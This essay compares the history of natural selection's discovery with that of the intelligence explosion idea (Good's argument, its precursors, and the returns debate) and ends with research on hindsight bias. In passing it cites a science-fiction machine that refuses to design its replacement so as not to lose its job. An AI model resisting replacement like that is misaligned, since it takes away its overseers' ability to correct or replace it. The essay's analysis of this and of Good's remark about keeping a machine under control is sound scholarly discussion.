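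In *Nullius in Verba* (2014), the criminologist Mike Sutton accused Darwin of plagiarizing Matthew. He found that several writers, including some whom Darwin knew, had cited Matthew's book before 1858. He also argued that Matthew's theory ran through the book's main text, whereas Darwin had told his readers that it lay in scattered passages of an appendix. Sutton is partly right on the second point. Matthew's 1860 letter quoted from both the main text and the appendix, and Darwin admitted privately that the passages were in three places.

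*Did Darwin plagiarize Matthew part 7* (2016) replies that some passages in the main text look like natural selection in retrospect, but that a reader in 1831 could have read them without learning that species change. A citation of a book on timber also doesn't show that anyone passed on its theory. The encyclopedia article *Patrick Matthew* finds "no hard evidence" that Darwin or Wallace had come across Matthew's work, and according to Pearson, Darwin's private notebooks show that he reached the principle independently.

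Matthew published the theory before Darwin and Wallace, whether or not Darwin had read him, and that matters more here than the charge of plagiarism. This shows that someone could state the whole theory by 1831 without having sailed round the world. But Matthew did not make a case for it. He gave it a few pages, with hardly any examples of particular species.

The book's title doesn't fully explain his obscurity, because the papers by Darwin and Wallace also drew little attention when Lyell and the botanist Joseph Hooker presented them to the Linnean Society in 1858. Darwin could later remember only one published notice, in which Samuel Haughton of Dublin judged that everything new in the papers was false and everything true in them was old. Naturalists took the theory seriously only after the *Origin* came out in 1859, with hundreds of pages of evidence.

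### Two routes to one theory

Darwin left England on HMS Beagle at the end of 1831 with the first volume of Charles Lyell's *Principles of Geology*. Lyell explained mountains and valleys by causes that people can still observe, such as erosion and earthquakes, acting over immense periods. He did not extend the method to living things. He thought species died out and new ones appeared from time to time, but he did not believe that one species turned into another.

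During the voyage Darwin found a strange pattern in where species live. The animals of temperate South America resembled those of the American tropics more than those of temperate countries elsewhere. Species on the Galápagos and the Falklands resembled species on the nearby continent more than those of other islands. The extinct animals of a continent resembled its living ones. In *A Chronology of Ideas on Origins and Change* (1998), the biologist Paul Handford points out that a creator could have produced any pattern, whereas common descent requires something like this one. In early 1837 the ornithologist John Gould told Darwin that his mockingbirds from different Galápagos islands belonged to separate species. That summer Darwin began his first notebook on how species change.

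Darwin therefore believed that species changed, but he did not yet know why. According to his autobiography, he soon realised that breeders succeed by selection, but could not see how selection could happen in nature. (Some historians who have studied his notebooks think the comparison with breeders became clear to him only later.) On 28 September 1838 he read the *Essay on the Principle of Population* by the clergyman and economist Thomas Malthus, who argued that human numbers tend to outrun the supply of food. In the recollection that UEfAP reprints, which gives the month as October, Darwin says it struck him at once that favourable variations would tend to survive and unfavourable ones to disappear. He says this gave him "a theory by which to work".

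Malthus helped Darwin see how many plants and animals must die young. Darwin later borrowed a calculation from Linnaeus, the Swedish naturalist, about an annual plant that produces only two seeds. If every seed grew and did the same, there would be about a million plants after twenty years (2^20). No species keeps multiplying like this, so most seeds and young animals must die, in good years as well as bad, and a slight difference may decide which ones live. Malthus was also writing about members of a single species, and Darwin's theory needs competition within a species, such as between one stag and another.

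However, selection does not strictly require overcrowding. Handford notes that a faster-reproducing type will become more common even where food is unlimited, and Hutton described selection four years before Malthus published. Malthus seems to have prompted Darwin's idea without being necessary for it.

Wallace earned his living by collecting specimens, first in the Amazon and from 1854 in the Malay Archipelago. As a young man he had read *Vestiges of the Natural History of Creation* (1844), an anonymous bestseller by the Edinburgh publisher Robert Chambers, and it convinced him that species change. Chambers offered no believable mechanism, so Wallace looked for one. In his 1855 essay he argued that every new species appears close in place and time to an existing species that resembles it.

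In February 1858, while ill with fever in the Moluccas, Wallace thought about the checks on population that Malthus had described and saw that they would leave the best-fitted animals alive. By his own account, he was remembering a book he had read about twelve years earlier, although UEfAP's extract states that he wrote his paper within three days of reading it.

Wallace called his paper *On the Tendency of Varieties to Depart Indefinitely from the Original Type*, which is almost the reverse of Blyth's conclusion. He agreed that domestic animals would revert or die out in the wild. But he thought we could infer nothing about wild varieties from this, because domestic breeds live under human protection and may survive with features that would be useless in the wild. Wallace treated selective breeding as an objection to answer, whereas Darwin opened the *Origin* with it.

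Darwin and Wallace had both read Lyell and Malthus. Both had also collected for years in the tropics, where they handled many specimens of the same species and noticed how they differed from place to place. Most importantly, both already believed that species change and wanted to know the cause. Hutton and Blyth thought species were fixed, so they had no reason to ask whether selection could produce new ones. Matthew, who did conclude that it could, had also started with a question about species, asking why fossil species differ from one epoch to the next.

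### Old facts and new ones

In *The Growth of Biological Thought* (1982), the biologist Ernst Mayr divided Darwin's argument into five facts and three inferences. Only part of the argument depended on anything learned after about 1790.

| Fact | Was it new after about 1790? |
|---|---|
| Every species would multiply exponentially if all its young survived and bred | No, though Malthus made the point famous in 1798 |
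| Populations nevertheless stay roughly the same size | No |
| Food and other resources are limited | No |
| No two individuals are exactly alike | Breeders had always known it of livestock; naturalists documented it in wild species mostly after 1790 |
| Much of this variation is heritable | No |

Mayr used the first three facts to infer that members of a species struggle for existence. He then added the other two to infer that an individual's survival depends partly on what it inherited, which is natural selection. Finally, he inferred that selection over many generations changes populations and produces new species.

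Muehlhauser looks right about the five facts, since a Greek farmer could have known nearly all of them. But these facts show only that selection happens. Most of the evidence that made the last inference believable was recent. In 1796 the French anatomist Georges Cuvier argued that mammoths were an extinct species, based on their bones. Around 1800 surveyors such as William Smith found that rock layers contain different fossils in a regular order. Collectors worked out which species live on which islands. Anatomists found features that made little sense if each species had a separate design, such as teeth in the embryos of whales that have none as adults.

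Mayr mostly blamed the delay on essentialism, the belief that each species has a fixed nature and that individual differences are imperfections. Handford follows him but overstates the point in writing that in Darwin's day "all were essentialists". The clergyman and plant breeder William Herbert declared in 1822 that botanical species are only a more permanent class of varieties, and Matthew thought much the same. Gardeners, who saw new varieties appear every few years, may have found essentialism easier to give up than museum naturalists did.

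### How much time does selection need?

Some of the Greeks thought the world had always existed. Aristotle was one of them, but he also thought its species had always been the same. Lucretius believed that animals had a beginning, but he thought the world was young because no poet had recorded anything earlier than the wars of Thebes and Troy.

In Christian Europe the usual estimate of the Earth's age, based on the Bible, was about 6,000 years. In the 1770s the French naturalist Buffon published a figure of about 75,000 years, based on how fast heated iron balls cool. Soon afterwards Hutton found no trace of a beginning. In the first edition of the *Origin*, Darwin estimated that erosion had taken about 300 million years to wear down the Weald, a region of southern England. He dropped the figure after critics attacked it.

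A simple calculation shows why the length of time matters. Suppose a variant gives its carriers a 1% advantage in reproduction. Its odds (the number of carriers divided by the number of non-carriers) are then multiplied by 1.01 in each generation. To go from 1 in 1,000 to 999 in 1,000, the odds must rise from 1/999 to 999, a factor of 998,001. The number of generations t is

t = ln(998,001) / ln(1.01) ≈ 1,390

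Ten thousand such changes, one after another, take about 14 million generations. A plant that breeds once a year has time for only four of them in 6,000 years.

H. T. J. Norton and J. B. S. Haldane worked out calculations like this in the 1910s and 1920s, after genetics had given them rules of inheritance to start from. This arithmetic is also a simplification. Many variants can spread at once, which shortens the total time, but most new variants disappear by chance while still rare. Haldane found that a single new copy with a 1% advantage has only about a 2% chance of becoming established.

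Darwin could not do this calculation, so he had little to say when the physicist William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, calculated in the 1860s that the earth had probably been solid for about 100 million years. Darwin called this one of his "sorest troubles". Thomson's figure was far too low because he assumed that the earth had no internal source of heat and was losing its original heat by conduction alone. Yet even 100 million years would have been enough for seventy thousand successive changes in the annual plant, though neither man could have known that.

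### Jenkin's objection

The engineer Fleeming Jenkin found a worse problem in an 1867 review of the *Origin*. Like Darwin, he assumed blending inheritance, in which offspring fall midway between their parents. Suppose one animal is born with a useful new trait. It mates with an ordinary animal, so its young have half the trait. They also mate with ordinary animals, so their young have a quarter. After ten generations, each descendant has 1/1,024 of it. An advantage of 1% cannot make up for the trait halving in every generation.

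Darwin relied mainly on slight differences that many individuals share, whereas Jenkin's example concerned one exceptional animal. Still, Darwin admitted in the next edition that he had not appreciated how rarely single variations could last, whether slight or strongly marked. The objection also applied to shared differences. The statistician Ronald Fisher later showed that if animals mate at random and inheritance blends, the heritable variance (a measure of how much individuals differ) halves in every generation. After ten generations less than a thousandth is left, unless an enormous supply of new variation keeps arriving.

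Blending was false, and some of the evidence against it was already in print. In Maupertuis's German family, the extra fingers reappeared in remote descendants, which should not happen if blending dilutes a trait in each generation. Blyth described ancon sheep, a short-legged American breed descended from one odd ram. When they mated with ordinary sheep, the lambs usually took after one parent or the other, and twins often differed as much as their parents did. He also noted that albinos could have ordinary-looking young whose offspring were albino. Naturalists knew of many such cases but treated them as exceptions, perhaps because height and skin colour usually seem to blend. Gregor Mendel published the explanation in 1866, but few people noticed it until 1900.

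Mendel's answer is that parents pass on separate units, which we now call genes. A gene can go unseen for a generation, but it is not diluted. If one animal in a thousand starts with a variant, inheritance alone does not tend to make the variant rarer, so a 1% advantage can make it more common over the generations.

Even after biologists had genetics, they took years to accept selection. Many early geneticists studied large, sudden mutations. According to Handford, they regarded most ordinary variation as non-heritable noise and selection as insignificant. In 1918 Fisher showed that many genes of small effect together produce the kind of smooth variation that Darwin had described. Handford dates the general acceptance of selection to around 1940, after biologists had combined genetics with natural history and the study of fossils.

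Some critics also resisted natural selection because they took it to mean that everything was an accident. The astronomer John Herschel called it the "law of higgledy-piggledy" because it did not resemble the exact laws of physics. But Jenkin's objection was different, since a careful reader of the *Origin* could accept all of Darwin's facts and still conclude that the mechanism would fail.

### Was the theory ripe in 1858?

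Matthew, Darwin and Wallace identified natural selection as a cause of new species within 27 years of one another, and nobody is known to have done so in the previous two thousand years. Fossils, island species and Lyell's geology plausibly made the idea easier to reach.

The coincidence is weaker evidence of this than it looks, however, because Darwin and Wallace had so much in common. Two people who have read the same books and done the same kind of work are likely to have some of the same ideas, so their agreement shows that the theory was within reach of someone with that preparation. Pearson notes that Wells, Matthew and Darwin were all educated in Edinburgh, Hutton's home town, and suggests that Darwin may have half-remembered an idea from his student days. He offers no direct evidence, but if he is right, even these discoveries were less independent than they seem.

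Darwin did not think the subject had been "in the air", because he had sounded out many naturalists before 1859 and could not recall one who seemed to doubt that species are permanent. He believed instead that naturalists already knew countless facts that would fit together once someone explained a theory that could accommodate them. That would also explain Huxley's reaction, since he knew the facts before he read Darwin's book, which connected them.

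In *Darwin Deleted* (2013), the historian Peter Bowler imagines that Darwin is swept overboard during the Beagle voyage and never writes that book. Bowler thinks biologists would still have come to accept evolution in the later nineteenth century, but through theories in which life progresses towards a goal or parents pass on traits they acquire by effort. In his account, few people notice Wallace's paper, and natural selection becomes a leading theory only in the early twentieth century, once a science of heredity exists to support it.

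Wallace's role is the most doubtful part of this story. Bowler reads the 1858 paper as mainly about competition between varieties, but Wallace also wrote that the weakest individuals die and the most vigorous live on. Wallace had decades of work ahead of him and might well have written his own *Origin*. Bowler may also underrate how much Darwin's book helped the case for evolution in general, since Huxley had resisted evolution until he had a mechanism to consider.

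The actual history fits the rest of the story quite well, since most biologists accepted evolution within about twenty years of the *Origin* but kept doubting selection until after 1900. If Bowler is right, Darwin published some forty years before other biologists had the theory of inheritance that natural selection needed.

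## When could the intelligence explosion have been stated, and when was it?

Natural selection had several discoverers, but writers usually credit the intelligence explosion to I. J. Good, who worked on German codes with Alan Turing during the Second World War. His argument is short enough to check step by step, and one step has almost no support.

### Good's argument

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so he concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion. He added that people would never need to invent anything else, provided the machine was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. The argument takes up three sentences in a long paper mostly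 about how brains store and recall meanings.

The argument has four premises:

1. Machines can match human intellect and then surpass it.
2. Designing machines is intellectual work.
3. A better designer makes a still better designer.
4. The returns do not fall fast enough to stop the process.

Good spent most of the paper on the first premise. He expected the machine to contain a very large artificial neural network that learned from reward and punishment, much as a child does. He thought it more likely than not that someone would build the machine before 2000.

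The second premise is weaker than it sounds, because Good's definition compares the machine with one person at a time, and no single person designs a computer. A machine could outdo any individual engineer and still fall short of the whole industry. Good gave a possible answer in a 1962 essay, which pointed out that machines could link up and act as one, while human committees have to communicate by talking.

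The third premise follows from the other two. If people designed the first ultraintelligent machine, and it designs better than they do, then it can design something better than they could. The machine was the best they could design, so its successor will be better than it is. The same reasoning applies to the successor.

Good never stated the fourth premise in 1965. He came closest in his reply to B. V. Bowden, a British computing expert. Bowden had said on television in 1962 that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man, since it is easier to make human brains in the usual way. Good replied that if anyone could build such a machine, they could probably build an ultraintelligent one for twice the price. He took Bowden's remark as proof that "highly intelligent people can overlook" the explosion. The remark is also good evidence that the idea was not obvious at the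 time, even to someone who knew computers well.

The machine must also be willing to do the work. Good mentioned a science fiction story in which a machine refuses to design a better one because it doesn't want to lose its job. He answered that it could improve itself gradually by acquiring new equipment. The story's author must have imagined people asking a machine to design its own replacement before Good wrote about it. Good found it curious that the point came up so seldom outside science fiction.

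### Who came close before Good?

Many people predicted that machines would overtake humanity, but far fewer described the feedback loop in which a machine's greater ability lets it make the next machine even better.

In 1847 Richard Thornton wrote about a new calculating machine in the *Primitive Expounder*, an American religious journal. He feared that it would harm schoolchildren by sparing them mental effort. He then wondered whether such machines, once perfected, might think of a way to cure all their own defects and then produce ideas beyond human understanding. This sentence is remarkable for its date because it contains both self-improvement and superhuman intellect. But curing defects is a finite task, and Thornton did not suggest that the cured machine would use its new powers to improve itself again.

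The novelist Samuel Butler took the subject further in an 1863 letter to a New Zealand newspaper, four years after the *Origin*. Muehlhauser's (2012) timeline of early ideas about dangerous AI, *AI Risk & Opportunity*, quotes Butler's warning that "we are ourselves creating our own successors". Butler expected machines to acquire a self-regulating power that would serve them as intellect has served people, and he recommended destroying every machine.

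In his satirical novel *Erewhon* (1872), Butler put a longer version of the argument into a treatise that the narrator claims to translate. The treatise argues that machines have a reproductive system because they already make other machines. They need people to do this, but red clover also needs the bumblebee to reproduce, and nobody concludes that clover has no reproductive system. Butler also wrote that one locomotive's whistle warns another only through the driver's ears, and he imagined a day when the machine would hear for itself.

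This comes close to the first premise. The treatise concludes that the lives of people and machines differ more in degree than in kind. But in both texts it is people who improve the machines. Like the bee, they are part of the reproductive system, and Butler expected machines to supersede them "gradually". He applied Darwin's theory to machinery, and that theory does not require each generation to be better than the last at producing the next.

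In John W. Campbell's story "The Last Evolution" (1932), intelligent machines outlast humanity and then give way to intelligences of pure force. Muehlhauser lists it with Butler's warnings about machines replacing people, not among the precursors of the intelligence explosion. A series of increasingly intelligent beings is an example of Good's loop only if each being's greater intelligence causes the next to be more intelligent still.

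The mathematician John von Neumann came much closer in the late 1940s, while working out how a machine could build a copy of itself. He argued that below a certain level of complexity, machines make things simpler than themselves, as ordinary machine tools do, so a line of machines building machines would decline. Above that level, he told an audience in Illinois in 1949, the process can become "explosive", with each automaton producing others that are more complex and have "higher potentialities". The neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch, discussing the same proposal in 1952, added that a machine able to learn could make other machines better adapted to their surroundings.

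Muehlhauser seems right that von Neumann "came very close". He described a chain of machines, each more complex than its maker, but he did not compare the machines with people or argue that a more complex one would be a better designer. His Illinois lectures were not published until 1966, after Good's paper.

People more often cite a different remark by von Neumann. In a 1958 tribute, his friend Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation about how accelerating technological progress seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity" in human history. The science fiction writer Vernor Vinge, who made the word "singularity" famous, noted in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) that von Neumann seemed to be thinking of normal progress, not superhuman intellect. The less famous 1949 lecture is therefore better evidence that von Neumann was close to Good's idea.

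Turing discussed superhuman machines in two talks in 1951. In one, quoted in *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?* (Wilks, 2019), he said that if machines came to think better than people, "we should, as a species, feel greatly humbled", even if we could still switch them off. In the other, he predicted that thinking machines "would not take long to outstrip our feeble powers", because they would not die and could sharpen their wits by talking to one another, and he referred his listeners to *Erewhon*. He was describing rapid improvement through learning and conversation, and did not mention machines designing machines. A year earlier, he had written that a computer might help to make up its own programs. He therefore had most of the ideas needed to state the intelligence explosion, but he seems not to have combined them.

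Good (1951) came close to the same point in *Review of D. R. Hartree, Calculating Instruments and Machines*, where he suggested that a machine would probably cross the threshold from inferior to superior to man "if the machine could do its own programming". He later cited this review as an early statement of the intelligence explosion, though the sentence doesn't describe what would happen beyond the threshold.

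In 1956 the psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby argued that people could amplify intelligence as they already amplified physical power. Solving a problem, in his view, means selecting the right answer from many possibilities, and a device can do far more selecting than its designer did in building it. Similarly, genes build a brain that learns things no gene specified. Ashby's argument answers the common objection that a machine can never be cleverer than its maker. It covers one step of an intelligence explosion, in which a designer builds something cleverer than itself, but doesn't extend to repeating that step.

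In a lecture at IBM on 17 December 1958, Good described a loop in which machines design better machines. The printed version, *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (Good, 1959), says that once somebody had designed a good enough machine, at a cost of perhaps $100 million, it could go to work "designing an even better machine", and an "explosion" would then clearly occur. Good thought a mechanical brain would be of little use until it was near a "critical size", so very little time would pass between having no very good machine and having a great many excellent ones.

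The same lecture contains a more general idea of self-improvement. Good defined learning as changing a procedure in response to experience so that it tends to get better. The method for making those changes is also a procedure, so it can improve too, and so can the method for improving it. For example, a chess player who learns from old games might also learn how to study chess, by noticing that studying endgames helps more than studying openings.

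Muehlhauser's date of 1965 is about six years too late for the first clear statement, and his own timeline places the idea in 1959. Good had no known rival comparable to Wallace, but several people had worked out related ideas in the previous ten years, all after the first electronic computers were built.

### Could an ancient materialist have had the idea?

The Greeks had already imagined intelligence outside a skull, the step that Muehlhauser suggested was the main obstacle. In the *Iliad*, the smith-god Hephaestus has golden servants who look like young women and can think, talk and practise crafts. Aristotle remarked in the *Politics* that masters would not need slaves if shuttles could weave by themselves. But the Greeks had no account of how a golden servant could think, and Homer attributed the ability to the gods.

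The atomists had a physical theory of the mind, but it would have led them away from Good's idea. They held that the soul can think because its atoms are especially fine. Thinking therefore depended on the material, and an atomist who wanted to make a better mind would have looked for finer atoms. The modern hypothesis depends on nearly the opposite belief, that the same process can run on neurons, valves or silicon.

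Several critics of Muehlhauser make a related point about mechanism. Later materialists pictured the brain pumping a fluid through the nerves into the muscles. A stronger pump moves more fluid, but nothing in that picture suggests a pump that redesigns pumps. In 1936 Turing described a single machine that can carry out any computation, given the right instructions. Because it stores the instructions as symbols, like any other data, it can also read and rewrite them. Given such a machine, one that works on its own design is an ordinary engineering idea.

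Good gave a similar account in his 1958 lecture. People had been making aids to thought for over two thousand years, from Aristotle's logic to Babbage's unfinished engine, but he said that many scientists did not begin to suspect that robots were feasible until electronic computers arrived. Although the computers of the time did little that was close to thinking, their great speed and reliability in handling information were enough to change people's minds about what was possible.

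Muehlhauser's argument also requires progress to continue until it explains the mind. His critics go too far when they reply that the Greeks had no conception of scientific progress. Xenophanes wrote in the sixth century BC that the gods did not reveal everything to mortals at the start, but that mortals find out better in time by searching. Seneca, a Roman Stoic of the first century AD, expected later generations to explain comets and to be amazed that his own had not known such plain things. Historians have disagreed about how common this attitude was. J. B. Bury denied in 1920 that the ancients had a real idea of progress, but Ludwig Edelstein collected evidence in the 1960s that many of them did.

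Even so, the ancients seldom hoped for unlimited mastery of nature. Lucretius ended his fifth book with a history of ships, farming, law and poetry, in which people advanced step by step until their arts reached "the highest peak". Elsewhere he described the world as bound to perish. A reader of Lucretius would learn that knowledge had grown a great deal, but would have little reason to expect that people would one day understand how the mind works and rebuild it.

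Understanding intelligence also doesn't lead to improving it as surely as Muehlhauser suggested. William Harvey showed in 1628 that the heart pumps blood around the body, but no artificial heart yet lasts as long as a healthy natural one. Nor is understanding strictly necessary, because engineers might, as Good noted, copy the brain's structure without knowing how it works. A Greek who accepted that minds are physical would have needed a further reason to think that people could make better ones.

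The Greeks did have one part of the idea, the feedback loop. Plato wrote in the *Republic* that a state, once it has started well, grows like a circle. Good upbringing produces people with good natures, who, if they are also well educated, grow up better than their parents and have better children in turn, as happens with other animals. This describes feedback more clearly than anything in Butler. But Plato was not a materialist, he was writing about character at least as much as intellect, and he thought that even the best state would eventually decay.

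Someone in the middle of the nineteenth century could plausibly have stated the whole intelligence explosion hypothesis. Babbage had designed a general-purpose computer, and in 1843 Ada Lovelace explained that it might work on things other than numbers, such as musical notes, though she also wrote that it had "no pretensions whatever to originate anything". Faith in progress was common, and within twenty years Butler had described machines as our successors. If these ideas were enough, the hypothesis came about a century late. If it also needed Turing's 1936 work, the delay was only about twenty-two years, which is short for an idea that hardly anyone had a practical reason to pursue.

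### Why the fourth premise is not a deduction

In 1965 Good called the explosion unquestionable, but three years earlier he had been less certain about one part of it. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) imagined educating a machine, teaching it how it was built and asking it to design a larger and far more economical one. He also considered that machine intelligence might have a "ceiling", in which case he thought the best hope of explosive progress would be to breed human geniuses. He regarded it as "odds on", or more likely than not, that there was no ceiling.

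He suggested that a brain with too many neurons might become impossible to organise, like an overgrown business, and that this might explain why people are not cleverer. But he thought there were better explanations, such as that a larger head would make the body top-heavy. He also guessed that a machine with the potential of a human baby would cost many times as much to build as one with the potential of a small lizard, but that going from the human baby to a baby Newton would add only a small percentage. An editor of the volume added a note suggesting that some problems, such as psychical research, might defeat even a very good artificial intelligence for a long time.

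An example shows why the first three premises are not enough. Suppose a machine that scores 100 on some test of design ability designs one that scores 110. That machine designs one that scores 115, the next scores 117.5, and so on, with each gain half as large as the one before. Every machine is better than its designer, just as Good said, but none reaches 120.

We can describe a wider range of possibilities with one equation:

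dI/dt = c·I^k

Here I is the level of intelligence, t is time and c sets the overall speed. The exponent k measures how strongly the present level of intelligence affects the rate of improvement. It combines two opposing effects, because a better designer gets more done but the remaining improvements may be harder to find. If I starts at 1 and c is 1, the solution is I = e^t when k is 1, and otherwise

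I = (1 + (1 − k)·t)^(1/(1 − k))

| k | I at t = 0.1 | I at t = 0.9 | Time to reach I = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.10 | 1.9 | 999 |
| 0.5 | 1.10 | 2.1 | 61 |
| 1 | 1.11 | 2.5 | 6.9 |
| 2 | 1.11 | 10 | 0.999 |

When k is 2, intelligence becomes infinite at t = 1. It doubles by t = 0.5, again by 0.75 and again by 0.875, so each doubling takes half as long as the last. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who later co-founded the institute that Muehlhauser led, made an argument of this form in 1996. He reasoned that if human researchers double the speed of computers every two years, researchers who run on those computers will need two years for the next doubling, one year for the one after that, and then six months. No real machine can become infinitely intelligent, so the equation must eventually fail, but it could hold long enough to matter.

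When k is 0.5, intelligence also grows without limit and keeps speeding up in absolute terms, though each doubling takes longer than the last. Whether that counts as an explosion depends on the unit of time. Intelligence rises a thousandfold in about five years if one unit is a month, but in six centuries if it is a decade. We can't work out k or c from Good's argument.

By t = 0.1 intelligence has risen by 10 or 11% for all four values of k, so only a very precise measurement could distinguish the cases. Someone who watches the beginning of the process may therefore learn little about how it will end. The quantity r in the paper by Hinton and his co-authors has much the same role as k, and in simple models of this kind r is above 1 exactly when k is.

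The equation also assumes that intelligence has a natural scale, but it doesn't have one. If I grows exponentially, its logarithm grows linearly, so two people using different scales can watch the same machines and disagree about whether progress is accelerating. It helps to ask about something concrete, such as how long the machines take to do a given piece of research.

However, the fourth premise does not require returns to hold up for ever. Drew McDermott, a computer scientist, had objected to the hypothesis using complexity theory, which studies how quickly the work needed to solve a problem grows with its size. Muehlhauser and Salamon answered that an explosion in their sense requires only that a program improve itself until it vastly outperforms humans, after which it may reach a limit. In the example of the test scores, a limit of 120 would be disappointing, but people would probably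 still call it an explosion if the gains had faded at 12,000.

### The dispute over returns

Yudkowsky made the fourth premise the centre of the argument in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013). He asked what happens when a mind reinvests its work in making minds larger, faster or better designed, and called the result the returns on cognitive reinvestment. He proposed that people on every side write down the curves they believed in, so that others could check which were already inconsistent with history.

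One of his main pieces of evidence was human evolution. Brain tissue uses a great deal of energy, but our ancestors' brains kept growing for more than two million years, until they were over three times the size of a chimpanzee's. If extra intelligence had quickly stopped being useful, natural selection would not have kept favoring larger brains. Humans also became vastly more capable than chimpanzees, enough to travel to the moon. Good's guess about the lizard and the baby Newton was a rough version of the same argument.

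This evidence counts against the view that returns collapse just above the level of a chimpanzee. It is weaker evidence about machines, because natural selection favors reproductive success, not skill at designing brains. It may have favored larger brains because they helped people win allies or find food. Our ancestors also did not use their larger brains to design the next ones, so their history is evidence about the value of intelligence but not about the loop.

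The artificial intelligence researcher François Chollet disputed the premise in a 2017 essay, *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion*. He argued that a person's ability to solve problems depends on the body, the surroundings and above all a civilisation's books, tools and institutions as well as the brain, so improving the brain alone soon meets other limits. He also pointed out that self-improving systems already exist, such as science, in which discoveries lead to better instruments and those lead to more discoveries. Yet in his view science has progressed at a roughly steady rate despite exponential growth in the number of researchers and the power of their computers, because each field gets harder as it advances and large groups struggle to share what they know.

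In the equation, steady progress means that k is about 0. This is a serious objection because it comes from a loop observed for centuries. But it depends on measuring scientific progress, and it is not clear how many ordinary discoveries equal Newton's laws. Yudkowsky answers that the loop has so far excluded its most important part, since scientists have improved their instruments and methods but have much the same brains as Aristotle. If machines could improve the intelligence that does the research, the past record of science would be a poor guide. That is a fair reason to discount Chollet's evidence, but it leaves Yudkowsky without a direct precedent.

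*It's not Intelligence* (2016), a post on the philosophy of mind blog Conscious Entities, questions whether inventiveness is a single ability that a designer could increase. It argues that Darwin and Wallace both discovered natural selection because of the reading and fieldwork they had in common, and that cleverness would not have been a substitute. The post also warns against assuming that thought speeds up with hardware, since neurons may already be close to a natural optimum.

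A machine could meet part of this condition easily, because it could read Lyell, Malthus and every book on livestock in an afternoon. But some of the evidence that persuaded Darwin was not in any library until collectors gathered it. Gould could tell him that his mockingbirds were separate species only because someone had shot the birds. How much this limits an explosion depends on how much of AI research is thinking and how much is waiting for experiments to finish. The economist Robin Hanson raised a further doubt in his debate with Yudkowsky, which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). He expected progress to come from many small improvements across the economy, and thought that no single machine would get far ahead of the rest by improving itself.

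All these people could accept Good's first three premises. They disagree about empirical facts, and a philosopher who knew only that minds are physical could not have settled their disagreement.

### How far the parallel with natural selection holds

Both of Muehlhauser's cases start from a modest change, such as a herd with slightly longer legs or a machine slightly better than its designer, and end with a vast one. The modest change is easy to accept, but the vast one depends on the gains continuing. Blyth understood selection but thought it could only keep a species near its original form. Someone today can likewise believe that machines will design better machines but expect the gains to fade, without contradicting the first three premises.

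The conditions for natural selection establish more than the conditions for an intelligence explosion. If heritable variation affects the number of offspring, a breeder can usually predict which way a population will move, and exceptions such as the balanced gene frequencies in Lewontin's case follow from the same arithmetic. Knowing that machines can design machines is not enough to predict even whether progress will speed up or slow down, which also depends on k. The closest counterpart to k in biology is the supply of new heritable variation, which also limits how far the process can go. But Darwin did not have to forecast that supply, because evolution had already happened. He could infer from fossils, island birds and the teeth of unborn whales that the process had not run out of variation.

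Good had no completed intelligence explosion to use as evidence. Measurements of a loop that is already running can help, but k may change as machines improve. It might be 1.5 while researchers are still finding easy gains and 0.5 once they have used them up. Progress would then really accelerate just before it slowed.

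## How much of the obviousness comes from already knowing the answer?

Muehlhauser found both ideas obvious, but only after he had learned them. That feeling may reflect what psychologists call hindsight bias, the tendency to overestimate how predictable something was once you know how it turned out.

### Four endings to one war

The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff tested this on Israeli students. In *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (1975), he gave them short passages about episodes they were unlikely to know, such as the war that began in 1814 between the British in India and the Gurkhas of Nepal. That passage said the Gurkhas had only about 12,000 men but were brave and fighting in mountains that suited them.

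Every student saw the same four possible endings. One group did not learn which had happened. Each of the other four groups read an extra sentence giving one of the endings as the true one, so three of these groups were misinformed. All the students then estimated how likely each ending had been, given the passage. These are the averages for one set of a hundred students:

| Ending | Students told no ending | Students told this ending |
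|---|---|---|
| British victory (true) | 33.8% | 57.2% |
| Gurkha victory | 21.3% | 38.4% |
| Stalemate without a peace settlement | 32.3% | 48.0% |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12.3% | 27.0% |

Students found an ending more likely when they believed it had happened, even if it hadn't. Fischhoff ran six versions of the test, using four episodes, and students gave the reported ending a higher probability in all 24 comparisons. The average increase was 10.8 percentage points, smaller than in the table. Hearing that an ending had happened roughly doubled the odds students gave it.

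The students' beliefs about who had won also affected which facts they thought mattered. The passage mentioned that British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses". In one set of students, those who thought the British had won rated this fact's relevance 5.78 on a seven-point scale, while those who thought the Gurkhas had won rated it 4.11. Knowing about natural selection may likewise make the differences between puppies in a litter look like a clue. A Greek farmer knew hundreds of other facts about animals and had no reason to single that one out.

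A student who hears that the Gurkhas won might reasonably conclude that mountains matter more in war than he had thought. Fischhoff therefore asked other students to answer as they would have done without knowing the ending. The average gain was still 9.2 points. It was 8.7 points when he asked students to guess the answers of people who had not been told. The students did badly at this last task, which is the most like asking what Aristotle should have seen. Fischhoff compared their position to solving a maze backwards, which hides the places where someone starting at the entrance might get lost.

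People also misremember their own predictions. Before President Nixon visited China and the Soviet Union in 1972, Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked students how likely various events were. Afterwards, if students believed an event had occurred, they remembered giving it a higher probability than they had. Huxley avoided this error in one respect, since he still remembered in 1887 why he had doubted evolution.

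### How large is the effect?

In 1977 Fischhoff and Paul Slovic extended the work to scientific results. In one of their examples, researchers inject a virgin rat with blood from a rat that has just given birth, to see whether the injected rat will behave like a mother. Some participants considered both possible results in advance, and others learned what the first rat had done. Those who had learned the result were more confident that further rats would do the same.

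Chen, Kwan and colleagues (2021), in *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias*, repeated one experiment from each paper. FORRT's catalogue of replications lists an effect of d = 0.60 with 890 participants for the 1975 experiment, on its page *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, and d = 0.40 with 608 participants for the 1977 paper, *On the psychology of experimental surprises*. Here, d is the gap between two group averages in standard deviations. If answers follow a bell curve, a d of 0.60 means that the average person who knew the outcome gave it a higher probability than about 73% of those who did not.

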